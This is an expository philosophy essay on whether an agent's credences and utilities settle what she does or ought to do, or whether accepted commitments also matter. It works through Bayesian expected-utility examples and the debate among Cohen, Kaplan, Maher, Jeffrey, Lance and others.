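# Whether an agent's credences and utilities determine its actions, or its accepted commitments must also be specified

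## What are credences, utilities and accepted commitments?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what their acts will lead to. Most of the philosophers, economists and statisticians who work on it start from how probable an agent finds the various ways the world might be and how much she values the various things that might happen. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces one of the first recorded uses of this approach to 1653, when Blaise Pascal argued that even a person who thinks God's existence unlikely should live piously, given the size of the reward and the punishment at stake. The modern form is usually called "Bayesian", after Thomas Bayes (1701–1761). Bayesians in this sense represent beliefs as degrees of confidence that ought to obey the laws of probability.

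Besides having degrees of confidence and values, people take claims for granted, defend them in argument, and adopt plans that they then feel bound to carry out. Philosophers have long disputed whether a description of an agent that includes her degrees of confidence and values must also mention any of this. Part of the difficulty is that "belief", "acceptance" and "commitment" each have several uses, so they need careful definitions.

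### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how probable an agent takes a claim to be. A credence of 1 means the agent is certain that the claim is true, 0 means certain that it is false, and 1/2 means completely undecided. Many authors call credences "subjective probabilities" or "degrees of belief". Bayesians hold that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability, so a rational walker who is 0.8 confident that a mushroom is an edible paddy straw cannot be more than 0.2 confident that it is a death cap.

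A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. Hunger and death are both bad, but a person who rates hunger at −1 might rate death at −100. The definition doesn't limit what an agent can value, though economists often assume that people value only their own wealth or welfare. A prisoner who cares about his partner's sentence as much as his own has different utilities from one who does not.

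To combine credences and utilities, decision theorists use a decision table, a grid with the available acts as rows and the possible states of the world as columns. Each cell gives the outcome of one act in one state, with its utility. The outcomes must include everything the agent cares about, and the states must not depend on which act she chooses. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the second condition with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam and uses "will pass" and "won't pass" as the states. Not studying is better in both columns of his table, because he has more fun either way. But these states violate the condition, because studying affects whether he passes.

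The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible utilities, with each one counted in proportion to the agent's credence in the state that would produce it. If act A leads to outcomes O₁, O₂, … Oₙ in states S₁, S₂, … Sₙ, then

EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + Cr(S₂) × U(O₂) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ)

where Cr(S) is the agent's credence in a state and U(O) is her utility for an outcome. The name misleads a little, because nobody need expect to receive this amount. If a meal of paddy straw is worth 1, death −100 and going hungry −1, eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, though the only possible results are 1 and −100. Leaving it alone has an expected utility of −1. The standard rule is to choose an act with the greatest expected utility, so the walker should leave the mushroom where it is, even though it is probably delicious.

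Averaging takes into account how likely an act's worst result is and the value of its other possible results. A more cautious person could compare only the worst results of each act. She would reach the same verdict about the mushroom, but she would ignore this other information. Suppose a farmer has 100 sheep that have drunk from a contaminated well and will die without an antidote, and that the antidote fails in one sheep out of a thousand. In the worst case, all the sheep die whether or not he treats them, so worst-case reasoning gives him no reason to treat them, and a reason not to if the antidote costs anything.

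### Sam and the board

We ordinarily explain an action by citing beliefs and desires, without assigning numbers to them. Sam walks along a narrow board over a shallow ditch because he wants his lunch, which is on the far side, and believes the board will get him there. MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief*, then imagines the board over a chasm a hundred metres deep. Sam still wants his lunch and still believes he would get across, but he sensibly stays where he is.

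Suppose lunch is worth 10 to Sam, staying put 0, falling into the ditch −5, and falling into the chasm −100,000. His credence that he would fall is 0.01 at both the ditch and the chasm. The columns describe what would happen if he tried, so that the states are independent of what he does.

| | Sam would keep his footing (0.99) | Sam would fall (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the ditch | 10 | −5 |
| Cross the chasm | 10 | −100,000 |
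| Stay put | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of crossing the ditch is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−5) = 9.85, compared with 0 for staying put. For the chasm, it is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100,000), or about −990. Sam has the same belief that he would get across, and the same credence, in both cases. Only the utility of falling differs. With these utilities, he should cross the ditch if his credence in falling is below two thirds, but he should cross the chasm only if that credence is below about 1 in 10,000.

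MacFarlane's own figures are less extreme. He assigns a utility of 1 to lunch, −1 to missing lunch, −1 to falling into the ditch and −1,000 to falling into the chasm. Crossing then has an expected utility of 0.98 for the ditch and −9.01 for the chasm, compared with −1 for staying put. If Sam were 0.999 confident of getting across, he ought to cross the chasm too. The pattern does not depend on these particular numbers.

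An obvious reply is that some of Sam's other beliefs have changed, since he believes that a fall into the chasm, unlike one into the ditch, would seriously harm him. MacFarlane answers that this belief is not enough, because Sam could hold it and still cross sensibly if the board had guardrails or if he were extremely sure of his balance. The explanation must also include a belief about how likely he is to fall. Believing oneself 1% likely to fall may just be having a credence of 0.01, in which case the explanation still relies on a credence. If it is something more, only someone with the concept of probability can believe it, yet crossing the chasm could be just as foolish for someone without that concept. MacFarlane also stipulates that Sam has no fear of heights that would make him wobble. He does not claim to have fully defended the view that graded attitudes are what explain action,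 and he assumes it in the rest of his essay. Still, a list of what Sam believes and wants, without degrees, seems too coarse to distinguish the ditch from the chasm.

### Prediction and justification

MacFarlane uses credences and utilities both to explain what Sam does and to show that it is rational. These are separate claims. The predictive claim is that an observer who knows an agent's credences and utilities can work out what she will do. The justificatory claim is that such an observer can work out what it is reasonable for her to do.

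Some writers have treated a credence as a disposition to bet, so that having a credence of 0.5 in red means being ready to stake money on red at even odds. Suppose a compulsive gambler bets on red at even odds every night, on a roulette wheel where 18 of the 37 pockets are red. An observer who attributes to him a credence of at least 0.5 in red will predict his bets very well, but few people would conclude that the bets are reasonable. A person can be disposed to bet at certain odds, and act on that disposition every time, yet be irrational. Lance (1995), in *Subjective Probability and Acceptance*, appeals to such gamblers to argue that a theory of rational choice cannot equate credences with betting dispositions.

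Requiring credences to obey the laws of probability does not help much. Lance imagines George, who has seen a coin land heads 100,000 times in a row and still has a credence of 0.5 in heads on the next toss. George need not have broken any law of probability, and if he bets on tails at even odds, he acts in keeping with his credence. But other people will still ask him why he disregards the evidence, and they will want a better answer than that his credences are consistent.

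For this reason Lance takes the Bayesian justification to be conditional. Bayesians can work out what it is rational for an agent to do provided that her credences and utilities are reasonable, but they have little to say about whether they are. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* likewise separates the question of how to act in light of one's beliefs and goals from the question of whether those beliefs and goals are reasonable. The standard also depends on what an agent knows at the time. A doctor may know that vaccination kills about one child in a million and recommend it during a smallpox outbreak. Given her information, her recommendation was sound even for a child who then dies.

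An act can also be justified without being the one we would predict. Lance requires only that a theorist could in principle carry out the calculation. The agent need not be able to do it herself, since it may be too long for her or not worth her time. An act can therefore be right for a person who does not know that it is and who does something else. Her habits and blind spots help to predict what she will do, but they are not reasons for or against doing it.

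### Accepting what one does not believe

An agent can accept a claim, in the sense of taking it as given when deciding what to do, without believing it. For example, a defence lawyer may believe from the evidence that her client is guilty, but take his innocence as given in court when she decides which witnesses to call and what to ask them. Soter remarks in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* that such a lawyer might accept this in court and then stop accepting it when she meets friends for brunch. Her belief about what he did is the same in both places.

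The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worked out the distinction between belief and acceptance in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). His definitions, which Dellsén quotes in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, are roughly as follows. A person believes a claim if they are disposed to feel it is true when the matter comes up, whether or not they are willing to act or reason accordingly. A person accepts a claim if they have or adopt a policy of treating it as given, by including it among their premises for deciding what to do or think, whether or not they feel it is true.

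It follows, for Cohen, that acceptance is voluntary, all-or-nothing, and closed under the deductions that the agent recognises. A person cannot decide to feel that a claim is true, but she can adopt a policy of treating it as true, much as she can adopt a policy of exercising three times a week, to use Dellsén's comparison. The feeling that a claim is true can range from an inkling to complete assurance, whereas the claim is either among her premises or not. If she accepts some premises and recognises that a conclusion follows from them, she also accepts the conclusion.

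Closure distinguishes acceptance from high credence. Dellsén considers two independent claims, each with a credence of 0.94. The credence that both are true should be 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88, and with ten such claims the credence that all are true drops to about 0.54. An agent who accepts each of the ten, and sees that their conjunction follows, accepts the conjunction just as fully. On Cohen's view, a historian who accepts every claim in the body of her book must therefore accept that it contains no errors, so she cannot rationally admit in the preface, as conscientious authors often do, that she has made a mistake somewhere. Dellsén would avoid this problem by requiring closure only for the claims that a person treats as given in order to explain a particular subject.

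Michael Bratman makes context part of the notion of acceptance, whereas Cohen allows for a policy that covers some or all contexts. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable for a person to accept a claim in one context but not in another, even though the claim is relevant in both. In a given context, she may accept things she does not believe and leave out some things she does believe. Bratman denies that this is mere supposition or pretence. The proposal is part of his wider work on planning, where he explains that earlier intentions narrow the options a person goes on to consider.

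Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, gives an example of such pressure from American football. The captain of the defence has to line up his players before he can know what the other side will do. He thinks it most likely that the opposing quarterback will send the fullback into the middle of the line, but he has played too many games to feel sure of it. So he accepts that this is the play and arranges his men accordingly. Alston adds that the captain could have made it a working assumption without accepting it, since accepting a claim involves a more positive attitude than assuming it for the sake of action. Similarly, Dellsén does not count people who assume a claim only to explore its consequences, for instance to refute it, as accepting it, because they have no policy of relying on it.

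Philosophers disagree about how acceptance and belief are related. Cohen allows that one can accept a premise one also believes, while Alston sees no point in accepting a claim one already firmly believes. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* treats acceptance as distinct from belief in the strict sense but resting on it, and therefore as a species of belief. That view fits the lawyer less well than the captain, who at least thinks his premise likely. Soter, like Cohen and Bratman, holds that accepting a claim does not entail any particular confidence that it is true. In this respect, acceptance is quite unlike Isaac Levi's full belief, in which an agent rules out a claim's falsity as a serious possibility.

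### Acceptance as an undertaking to others

Lance's notion of acceptance is more social. He begins with a definition by Mark Kaplan, a Bayesian, on which a person accepts the claims she would defend if her aim were to defend the truth. Kaplan left fairly open what defending a claim involves, so Lance adds an account of assertion from the philosopher Robert Brandom. For Lance, accepting a claim means committing oneself to defend it against legitimate challenges, either by giving evidence for it or by refuting claims that conflict with it.

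A scientist who defends a theory undertakes to answer only legitimate challenges, which don't include a sceptic's doubt that anybody knows anything. She may also defer to experts, although reporting that some expert has a good argument is different from undertaking to defend the claim herself with the expert's help. If she meets the challenges, she gains what Lance calls entitlement, which means that others must allow her to use the claim as a premise in arguing for further claims and in justifying her actions. If no challenge is legitimate, she has this entitlement without having to defend the claim. If she fails to meet a challenge that she ought to have met, she loses the entitlement, including the right to justify her actions by appeal to the claim.

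Like Cohen, Lance treats acceptance as all-or-nothing and distinct from certainty. He says that he undertakes to defend every assertion in his paper and assigns none of them a probability of 1. However, Cohen's acceptance is a policy that an agent can choose to adopt, whereas Lance insists that acceptance need not be a conscious state. A person may accept a claim she has never considered, because she already reasons in a way that she would have to defend or give up if somebody objected to the claim. Cohen would say that the lawyer accepts her client's innocence in court. By Kaplan's test she probably does not, because the test is whether she would defend the claim if she were aiming at the truth, and in court she is aiming at an acquittal.

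### Two senses of "commitment"

Frankish (2004), in *The premising machine*, reads Cohen's acceptance as committing oneself to a policy of action, and Lance describes his own as a commitment to defend a claim. Lance points out in a note that "commitment" has two senses. In the normative sense, a man who has signed a contract to deliver a package by six in the morning is committed to delivering it because the contract binds him, even if he would much rather do something else. The dispositional sense applies to a man who is deeply committed to living in squalor, which means only that he is strongly disposed to live that way. Lance suggests that the everyday notion of belief mixes the two. He thinks that believing something may be having a standing disposition to make assertions, and making an assertion binds the speaker to defend it.

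The ambiguity matters because dispositions bear directly on what a person will do, while obligations bear directly on what is justified. If the man with the contract has no inclination to get up at five, an observer who relies on his signature will be wrong about the package. The signature still gives the customer grounds for complaint, whatever the man's inclinations. Obligations can also help a forecaster, because people who know they will lose a customer, or lose their standing in an argument, have a motive to do what they are bound to do. But how much this helps depends on how the person responds to being bound, and some people hardly respond at all.

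An accepted commitment is a commitment in the normative sense, meaning a claim or course of action that an agent has undertaken to stand by and that others can criticise her for abandoning without a reason. Two agents might have the same credences and utilities but have accepted different commitments. Many Bayesians have denied that such agents could differ in what they ought to do or in what they will do, on the ground that credences and utilities already supply everything that acceptance could contribute to a decision. Lance argues that the agents could differ in what they ought to do. He expressly leaves aside how states of the mind or brain produce action, so his argument, even if it succeeds, leaves open whether they could differ in what they will do.

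## Why have Bayesians held that acceptance makes no difference to action?

Bayesians who think that acceptance is irrelevant to decisions can point to an example in Kaplan's *The Bayesian Challenge* (1996). A detective has finished investigating a crime and is between 80% and 90% confident that a certain lawyer committed it. She reports this to her superior, and they discuss how good a case they could make in court. A colleague then tells her that he knows how confident she is but wants to know whether she believes the lawyer did it. It is hard to see why anyone would need her answer to decide what to do next.

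Suppose the detective's credence that the lawyer did it is 0.85, and that taking the case to the district attorney is worth 10 if the lawyer is guilty and −40 if she is innocent, compared with 0 for dropping it. Taking it forward has an expected utility of 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−40) = 2.5, so the detective should do so. A second detective has the same credence and utilities but won't say that she believes the lawyer did it. Taking the case forward has the same expected utility for her, because the calculation uses only credences and utilities.

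### The argument step by step

Kaplan and Patrick Maher turned this thought into a general argument. Maher published his version in 1986 as *The Irrelevance of Belief to Rational Action*. Both often write "belief" for the all-or-nothing attitude that is here called acceptance. In a passage that Lance quotes, Kaplan reasons roughly as follows:

1. A rational person's credences and utilities determine her decisions.
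2. No definition in terms of credence captures what acceptance is.
3. Nobody has given a credible account of how accepting a claim makes any difference to the way a rational person conducts her life.
4. So we have, as yet, no reason to give acceptance a place in a theory of rational persons.

If acceptance were a kind of credence, it would affect decisions as credence does, but mentioning it would add nothing new. If it is something else, it needs a separate role in determining action, but credences and utilities already seem to determine it fully.

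This is a challenge, not a proof, because someone might still find such a role for acceptance. Sargent (2009) reports in *Answering the Bayesian Challenge* that Maher and Kaplan considered two accounts of acceptance. Accepting a claim might mean acting as if it were true, or as if its probability were above some threshold. Maher did not rule out other accounts, though he seemed to think that his opponents had to produce one.

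If Sam acted as if the claim he accepts were true, he would wrongly step onto the board at the chasm. Acting as if the claim's probability were above a threshold is too crude. With a threshold of 0.9, claims with credences of 0.91 and 0.99999 both qualify, but only the second might be safe enough to risk one's life on. If Sam uses his credences to tell them apart, they guide his decision rather than his acceptance of the claims.

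### Could acceptance be a kind of credence?

Perhaps to accept a claim is simply to have a high enough credence in it, say at least 0.99. Lotteries are the standard objection. Suppose a person knows that exactly one of the 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery will win. Her credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so on this proposal she accepts that it will lose, and the same goes for every other ticket. She is also certain that one of them will win, so she accepts that too. She therefore accepts 1,001 claims that she can easily see cannot all be true.

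The problem arises by the eleventh ticket. Her credence that none of the first *k* tickets will win is 1 − *k*/1,000, which is 0.99 for ten tickets and 0.989 for eleven. With a threshold of 0.99, she accepts of each of the first eleven tickets that it will lose, but she does not accept that all eleven will lose. The same problem arises for any stricter threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough. In a lottery with *n* tickets, the credence that a given ticket will lose is 1 − 1/*n*, which reaches a threshold *t* whenever *n* is at least 1/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 0.9999, 10,000 tickets are enough.

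A historian who admits in her preface that her book contains mistakes has the same problem without a lottery. Suppose she makes 1,000 independent claims and has a credence of 0.995 in each. Her credence that they are all true is 0.995^1,000, or about 0.007, so her credence that at least one is false is about 0.993. If she accepts any claim in which her credence is above 0.99, she accepts every claim in the book and also accepts that at least one of them is false.

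A defender of the threshold could say that a person need not accept the conjunction of all the claims she accepts. This reply is consistent, and it is sensible for high credence, but it removes what made acceptance useful in argument. Someone who argues from eleven premises relies on all of them at once. If she can accept each premise without accepting that they are all true, then accepting them does not entitle her to the conclusion.

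Some philosophers let the credence threshold for belief vary with what is at stake. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, call this view "pragmatic credal reductivism" and argue against it. Roughly, it holds that believing a claim is having enough credence in it to make it rational to act as if it were true, in the situations that matter. This would explain why someone asked to bet her life on a claim may stop counting as believing it, even though her evidence hasn't changed. But the view doesn't help defend acceptance against Kaplan and Maher, because her credences and the stakes settle what it is rational for her to do, and whether she counts as believing the claim follows from that.

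The other reduction identifies acceptance with a credence of 1. This solves the lottery problem, because nobody who understands the lottery is certain that ticket 1 will lose. It also solves the problem about taking claims together, because if ten claims each have a credence of 1, so does their conjunction. But it gives the wrong result for some bets. Suppose a woman accepts that her car is outside her house, and somebody offers her a bet in which she wins a penny if it is and loses everything she owns if it isn't. If losing everything has a utility of −L and the penny a utility of 0.01, the bet's expected utility is 1 × 0.01 + 0 × (−L) = 0.01, however large L is. On this reduction, she ought to take the bet, and a similar one on every other claim she accepts.

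Such a person also could never learn that she was wrong by following the usual Bayesian rule, which replaces each credence with her earlier credence conditional on the new evidence. If her credence in a claim is 1, it remains 1 conditional on any evidence to which she gave a positive credence. Yet scholars readily accept claims that they expect to revise. Isaac Levi does assign credence 1 to full beliefs, so he needs a separate account of how a person can give them up.

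Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, challenges both reductions from the other direction by arguing that a person can rationally have a credence of 1 in a claim without believing it. If he is right, no threshold is high enough to guarantee belief. Even without this argument, the lottery and the bets give Bayesians good reason to treat acceptance as something other than a credence, as Kaplan and Maher do.

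### Should scientists accept hypotheses at all?

Richard Jeffrey took a more radical position thirty years before Maher, in reply to the philosopher Richard Rudner. Rudner had argued that scientists must make value judgments because their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. He reasoned that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require such judgments, and concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them.

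His main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample make it very probable, though not certain, that the batch contains no active virus. Whether this is probable enough to accept depends on what the vaccine is for. Suppose the probability is 0.999, and protecting a patient has a utility of 1. If infecting a child has a utility of −10,000, inoculating one has an expected utility of 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−10,000), or about −9. If infecting a pet monkey has a utility of −100, inoculating the monkey has an expected utility of about 0.9. So the physician should not use the vaccine, but the vet should.

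Declaring the batch safe misleads the physician, and declaring it unsafe misleads the vet. A standard set by the most dangerous use would be too strict for every other use. Jeffrey's solution is for the scientist to give both the same probability and let each apply it to their own problem. He thinks this matters even more for scientific laws, which bear on so many different decisions that there is no single answer to how bad it would be to accept one wrongly.

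Jeffrey also rejects the common idea that we must treat an uncertain claim as certain in order to act on it. The ice will either hold a skater or not, which may suggest that she must accept that it will hold or stay off it. Jeffrey compares her to someone at a racetrack, who can't choose the odds but can decide whether they are worth taking. If the skater's credence that the ice will hold is 0.8, and an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, skating has positive expected utility, so she can choose to skate without supposing that the ice is certain to hold.

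He admitted that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis, and that it would be hard to apply even with one. He also admitted that it looks nothing like ordinary science. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

Rudner anticipated the proposal and objected that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.999 has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.999. Jeffrey answers that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses about probabilities than accepting any others. He still counts this among the most serious difficulties for his view and allows that they may be fatal to it, though he thinks they could not rescue the view that scientists accept hypotheses. His answer is convincing for a scientist who merely has a credence, since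 having a credence of 0.999 is different from having a view about what one's credence should be. It is less convincing for a scientist who reports a probability to a physician, because the physician can ask her why the figure is not 0.99, and she will have to defend it.

### What Kaplan and Maher leave for acceptance to do

Kaplan and Maher keep acceptance but don't think it guides practical decisions. Kaplan thinks we need it to describe the practice of putting forward claims as true, as he does in his own writing. On his definition of acceptance, the detective's colleague has asked a sensible question after all. The colleague wants to know whether she would assert and defend the claim that the lawyer did it if she cared only about getting at the truth, and he can't learn that from her figure of 0.85.

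Maher's account of how the detective should decide what to accept is itself Bayesian. His dissertation, *Rationality and Belief* (1984), argues that a person's beliefs are relevant only to her purely cognitive goals, and that a utility function can represent these goals. Suppose the detective assigns a utility of 1 to accepting the truth about the lawyer, −4 to accepting a falsehood, and 0 to suspending judgment. Accepting that the lawyer did it then has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−4) = 0.25, so she should accept it. A colleague with the same credence who is more worried about error, and assigns −9 to accepting a falsehood, should suspend judgment, and neither answer depends on what would happen to the lawyer.

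This gives Maher a reply to Jeffrey's example. If acceptance serves only cognitive goals, a scientist can accept that the vaccine is free of virus without telling anyone to inject a child with it. She doesn't need a standard of evidence that suits both the physician and the vet, because each of them should consult a probability anyway.

In his later book *Betting on Theories*, Maher defines acceptance as the mental state expressed by a sincere, intentional assertion. The chapter *The concept of acceptance* (1993) concedes that this helps only readers who already know what sincerity is, since he can define a sincere assertion only as one intended to express something the speaker accepts. A companion chapter, *The significance of acceptance* (1993), defends the notion by appeal to the history of science. Past scientists recorded many assertions and reasons for them, but very few probabilities,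 so a philosopher with no theory of acceptance can't say whether most of these recorded judgments were rational.

Asserting something is also an action, but Kaplan and Maher can still deny that acceptance helps explain what people do, because the decision to assert a claim depends on credences and utilities like any other decision. If the detective wants to tell the truth, her credence and her dislike of error determine what she should say. Acceptance then describes the outcome of weighing them and is not a further consideration. But this reply relies on the claim that credences and utilities are enough to determine a decision, which is the part of the argument that critics have attacked most directly.

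### Reasoners who cannot calculate everything

Ross and Schroeder describe a man named Renzo who has twenty minutes to return a DVD to a shop on Canal Street. The express train costs $3 and will certainly get him there in time. The Broadway train costs $2, but it has a 50% chance of skipping Canal Street, and then he would also pay a $5 fine. The expected cost of the Broadway train is 0.5 × $2 + 0.5 × $7 = $4.50, so Renzo takes the express.

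In working this out, Renzo treats it as true that he will lose only $2 if the Broadway train stops at Canal Street. He isn't certain of this, because the fare might have gone up, the train might be late, or he might be robbed on the way. Ten such possibilities, each of which may or may not occur, would give him 1,024 columns to consider instead of one, and twenty would give him more than a million. He could not work through them all before the shop closed. As Ross and Schroeder point out, Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, acknowledged that people have to treat some uncertain consequences as if they were sure.

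Renzo also cannot always stop to work out which possibilities he may ignore. That calculation would be unmanageable if it covered every possibility, and if it left some out, he would first need another calculation to decide which, and so on without end. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people must have automatic dispositions to treat some uncertain claims as true, and they identify believing a claim with having such a disposition.

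These dispositions should not be too rigid. In another of their examples, Hannah tells Sarah that the sandwich on the right of the fridge is almond butter and that another is peanut butter. Sarah relies on this when a friend without allergies comes to lunch. But when the guest is her nephew, who would die if he ate peanuts, she gives him the tuna sandwich, which she can recognise by sight. Her evidence about the sandwich on the right is the same both times, but the possibility that Hannah mixed up the two sandwiches is worth thinking about only when the nephew is there.

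Sargent argues that expected utility itself can favour acting on what one believes. Suppose a man believes that it will rain and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If a full calculation would improve decisions like this by 0.1 units of utility on average but require time and effort worth 0.3, he does better to take the umbrella without calculating. Keith Frankish had answered Maher and Kaplan by distinguishing two levels of mental process and holding that policies of relying on certain premises guide conscious decisions. Sargent thinks that the time and effort of calculating are enough to answer them without such a theory of the mind.

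He considers the objection that some other shortcut might be better, such as comparing only the worst result of each act. He answers that acting on a belief one already has takes even less effort. This leaves out the effort of forming the belief, which he thinks is reasonable because the man has already made that effort, whatever he does next. His view implies that two people with the same credences and utilities may differ in how they should decide, if only one of them already has a belief to act on. A Bayesian can treat this as a difference in their options, like the difference between a person who owns a calculator and one who does not.

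The shortcut would matter less if it always led to the same choice as a full calculation. In the chapter *Belief*, Weatherson (2024) develops Jonathan Weisberg's idea that believing something is being willing to use it as an input to deliberation. He cites Julia Staffel for the point that a person who relies on an outright belief rules out the possibility that it is false, whereas a person who reasons with a high credence does not.

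Weatherson illustrates this with two baseball fans, Sully and Mack, who can choose between two free bets. Bet A pays $50 if the Boston Red Sox win the World Series this year. Bet B pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully takes it as given that the Red Sox won in 2004, sees that bet B can't do worse than bet A, and chooses bet B. Mack wonders whether it might have been 2005, decides that 2004 is very likely right, and also chooses bet B.

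Here their choices are the same. But suppose that both have a credence of 0.95 that the Red Sox won in 2004, and that bet B pays only $51. Ignoring the small chance that another team won then and wins again now, if the Red Sox win this year, bet A is worth $50 and bet B has an expected value of 0.95 × $51, or about $48. Mack should switch to bet A. But if Sully still takes the 2004 result as given, he will take bet B, since $51 is more than $50. An observer who knew only their credences and how much they valued money would predict the wrong choice for one of them. She could still say which bet was better given their credences, and that Sully had not chosen it.

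Weatherson would not excuse everyone who reasons as Sully does. He imagines Stubbie, who navigates by a suburban street directory even when hiking, and who keeps taking the same claims for granted when a great deal is at stake. Stubbie is irrational, but he does believe these claims, and anyone trying to predict where he will walk needs to know about the directory.

A more ambitious reply does without credences. It has to explain why a person might sensibly pay $10 to insure her car against theft for five years, although she believes that nobody will steal it and that unnecessary insurance is a waste of money. On this proposal, she has a range of all-or-nothing attitudes, some stronger than belief and some weaker. Belief is the weakest one that normally makes it reasonable to take a claim for granted. When more is at stake, she needs a stronger one, and her attitude to the claim that nobody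 will steal the car may not be strong enough for her to turn down the insurance.

This would undermine the argument that only credences can explain rational action, but a few grades of attitude may be too coarse to explain it. If the car is worth $10,000 and she cares only about money, the insurance is worth buying at $10 when the chance of theft is above 0.1%, and at $20 when it is above 0.2%. She would need grades that distinguish these chances, and more grades for other prices. With enough of them, her attitudes would look very much like credences. She could instead have beliefs about how probable theft is, but then she would be using probabilities to decide.

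The replies based on limited time and effort show that people need acceptance in practice, but not that a rational agent needs it in principle. If Renzo could consider a million columns in an instant, he would have no reason to leave out the possibility of a robbery. These replies also defend something weaker than Lance's acceptance, because somebody can be disposed to ignore a possibility without having undertaken to justify ignoring it. Lance intends his own argument to apply to any agent whose options and circumstances a Bayesian can describe, however fast the agent calculates, because he thinks no finite table could include every possibility that matters.

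## Can a decision table be written without taking some claims for granted?

Lance builds his argument on a decision about whether to skate on a frozen lake. The skater has a credence of 0.9 that the ice is thick enough to hold her. Skating on thick ice is worth 5 to her, falling through thin ice −20, and staying off the lake −1 in either case.

| | Thick ice (0.9) | Thin ice (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
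| Skate | 5 | −20 |
| Don't skate | −1 | −1 |

Skating has an expected utility of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−20) = 2.5, so it seems she should skate. Lance then imagines a sniper in the woods who will shoot anyone who skates without falling through. If the sniper is there, skating on thick ice does not have a utility of 5.

Suppose that getting shot is worth −10,000, that the skater's credence in the sniper is *q*, and that she thinks his presence has nothing to do with the thickness of the ice. Then

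EU(skate) = 0.9 × [(1 − *q*) × 5 + *q* × (−10,000)] + 0.1 × (−20) = 2.5 − 9,004.5*q*

If *q* is 0.0001, skating is worth about 1.6, so she should skate. If *q* is 0.001, skating is worth about −6.5, so she should stay off the lake. The answer changes when *q* is about 1 in 2,600. Two skaters on either side of this figure could both say that a sniper was very unlikely. Both also fit the original description, since each is 0.9 confident that the ice is thick and values skating on it at 5 if nobody shoots her. But only the skater with the lower *q* should skate.

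This is a problem because Lance expects a theorist of rational decision to pick out a class of agents by their attitudes and give a principle that yields the right act for each of them. A list of correct verdicts, such as that Kaplan should drive and Jeffrey should take the train, isn't enough. If two agents in the class ought to do different things, the theorist hasn't described them fully enough. Lance aims to show that no finite description of credences alone is full enough, unless the agent is certain of some claims that could have been false.

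Lance's argument is about what the skaters ought to do, and it sets aside what causes them to act as they do. A skater whose credence that there is a sniper is 0.001 may never think of him while she laces up her skates. An observer who knows this can predict that she will skate without asking whether she would defend the claim that the woods are empty.

### Why a larger table does not help

Adding the sniper to the table gives it four columns, for thick and thin ice with and without a sniper, and distinguishes the two skaters. But skating on thick ice with a sniper in the woods is worth −10,000 only if his gun is loaded. Suppose the more worried skater, whose *q* is 0.001, has a credence of only 0.2 that a sniper's gun would be loaded, and thinks an unloaded gun would not make skating any worse. Skating is then worth 2.5 − 9,004.5 × 0.001 × 0.2, or about 0.7, so she should skate after all.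 Another skater with the same credences about the ice and the sniper, but a credence of 0.9 that his gun would be loaded, gets about −5.6 and should stay at home.

The less worried skater should skate even if she is certain that any sniper would have a loaded gun. A further possibility would change what she should do only if it were bad enough to offset its low probability. Lance suggests a dragon around the corner, a vampire, or an angry god who would consign her to hell.

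His general argument has six steps:

1. To fill in a cell of the table, somebody has to infer from a description of an act and a state how much the outcome is worth to the agent.
2. This inference is defeasible, which means that further information could undermine it even if the description is true.
3. So the inference relies either on an unstated premise, such as that there is no sniper, or on a conditional claim, such as that skating on thick ice would be worth 5.
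4. If the agent merely has a high credence in this premise or conditional, the table needs columns for the cases in which it is false, because a terrible outcome might outweigh its low probability.
5. Filling in the larger table requires more inferences of the same kind.
6. So a calculation can settle what an agent should do only if she accepts some claims that could have been false, or has a credence of 1 in them.

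It makes no difference if the skater has never thought about the conditional, since acceptance in Lance's sense need not be conscious.

The problem arises in everyday decisions as well as in cases with snipers and dragons. In *Defeasible Decisions*, Loui (2013) considers whether to rent an Alfa or an economy car. He puts the probability that his department will pay for the Alfa at 0.4, and renting it is worth 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't. The Alfa has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4, compared with 2 for the economy car. He then considers how annoyed his department chairman will be, and lowers the Alfa's utilities to 8 and −4. Its expected utility falls to 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0.8, so he should take the economy car. The probability that the department will pay is 0.4 in both calculations, but the utilities in the first relied on an incomplete description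 of what would happen.

Loui thinks deliberation works this way. A calculation is an argument for an act, and a calculation that takes more into account can defeat it. He contrasts this with Savage's view that anything missing from a table is already implicit in it, so spelling it out could never change the choice. On Savage's view, the Alfa should never have had a value of 10, because that figure should have allowed for the chairman's annoyance from the start.

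The philosopher Brad Armendt made a related suggestion to Lance. The figure for skating on thick ice could be an average over everything that might happen there, including a shooting. This average is 0.9999 × 5 + 0.0001 × (−10,000), or about 4, for the skater whose credence in a sniper is 0.0001, and about −5 for the one whose credence is 0.001. The skaters then have different utilities for skating on thick ice and no longer fit the same description. Lance replies that each must now either accept that her average is the right one or have a high credence that it is, and a high credence leads back to the regress. This reply assumes that the skater judges her average to be correct, which a Bayesian may well dispute.

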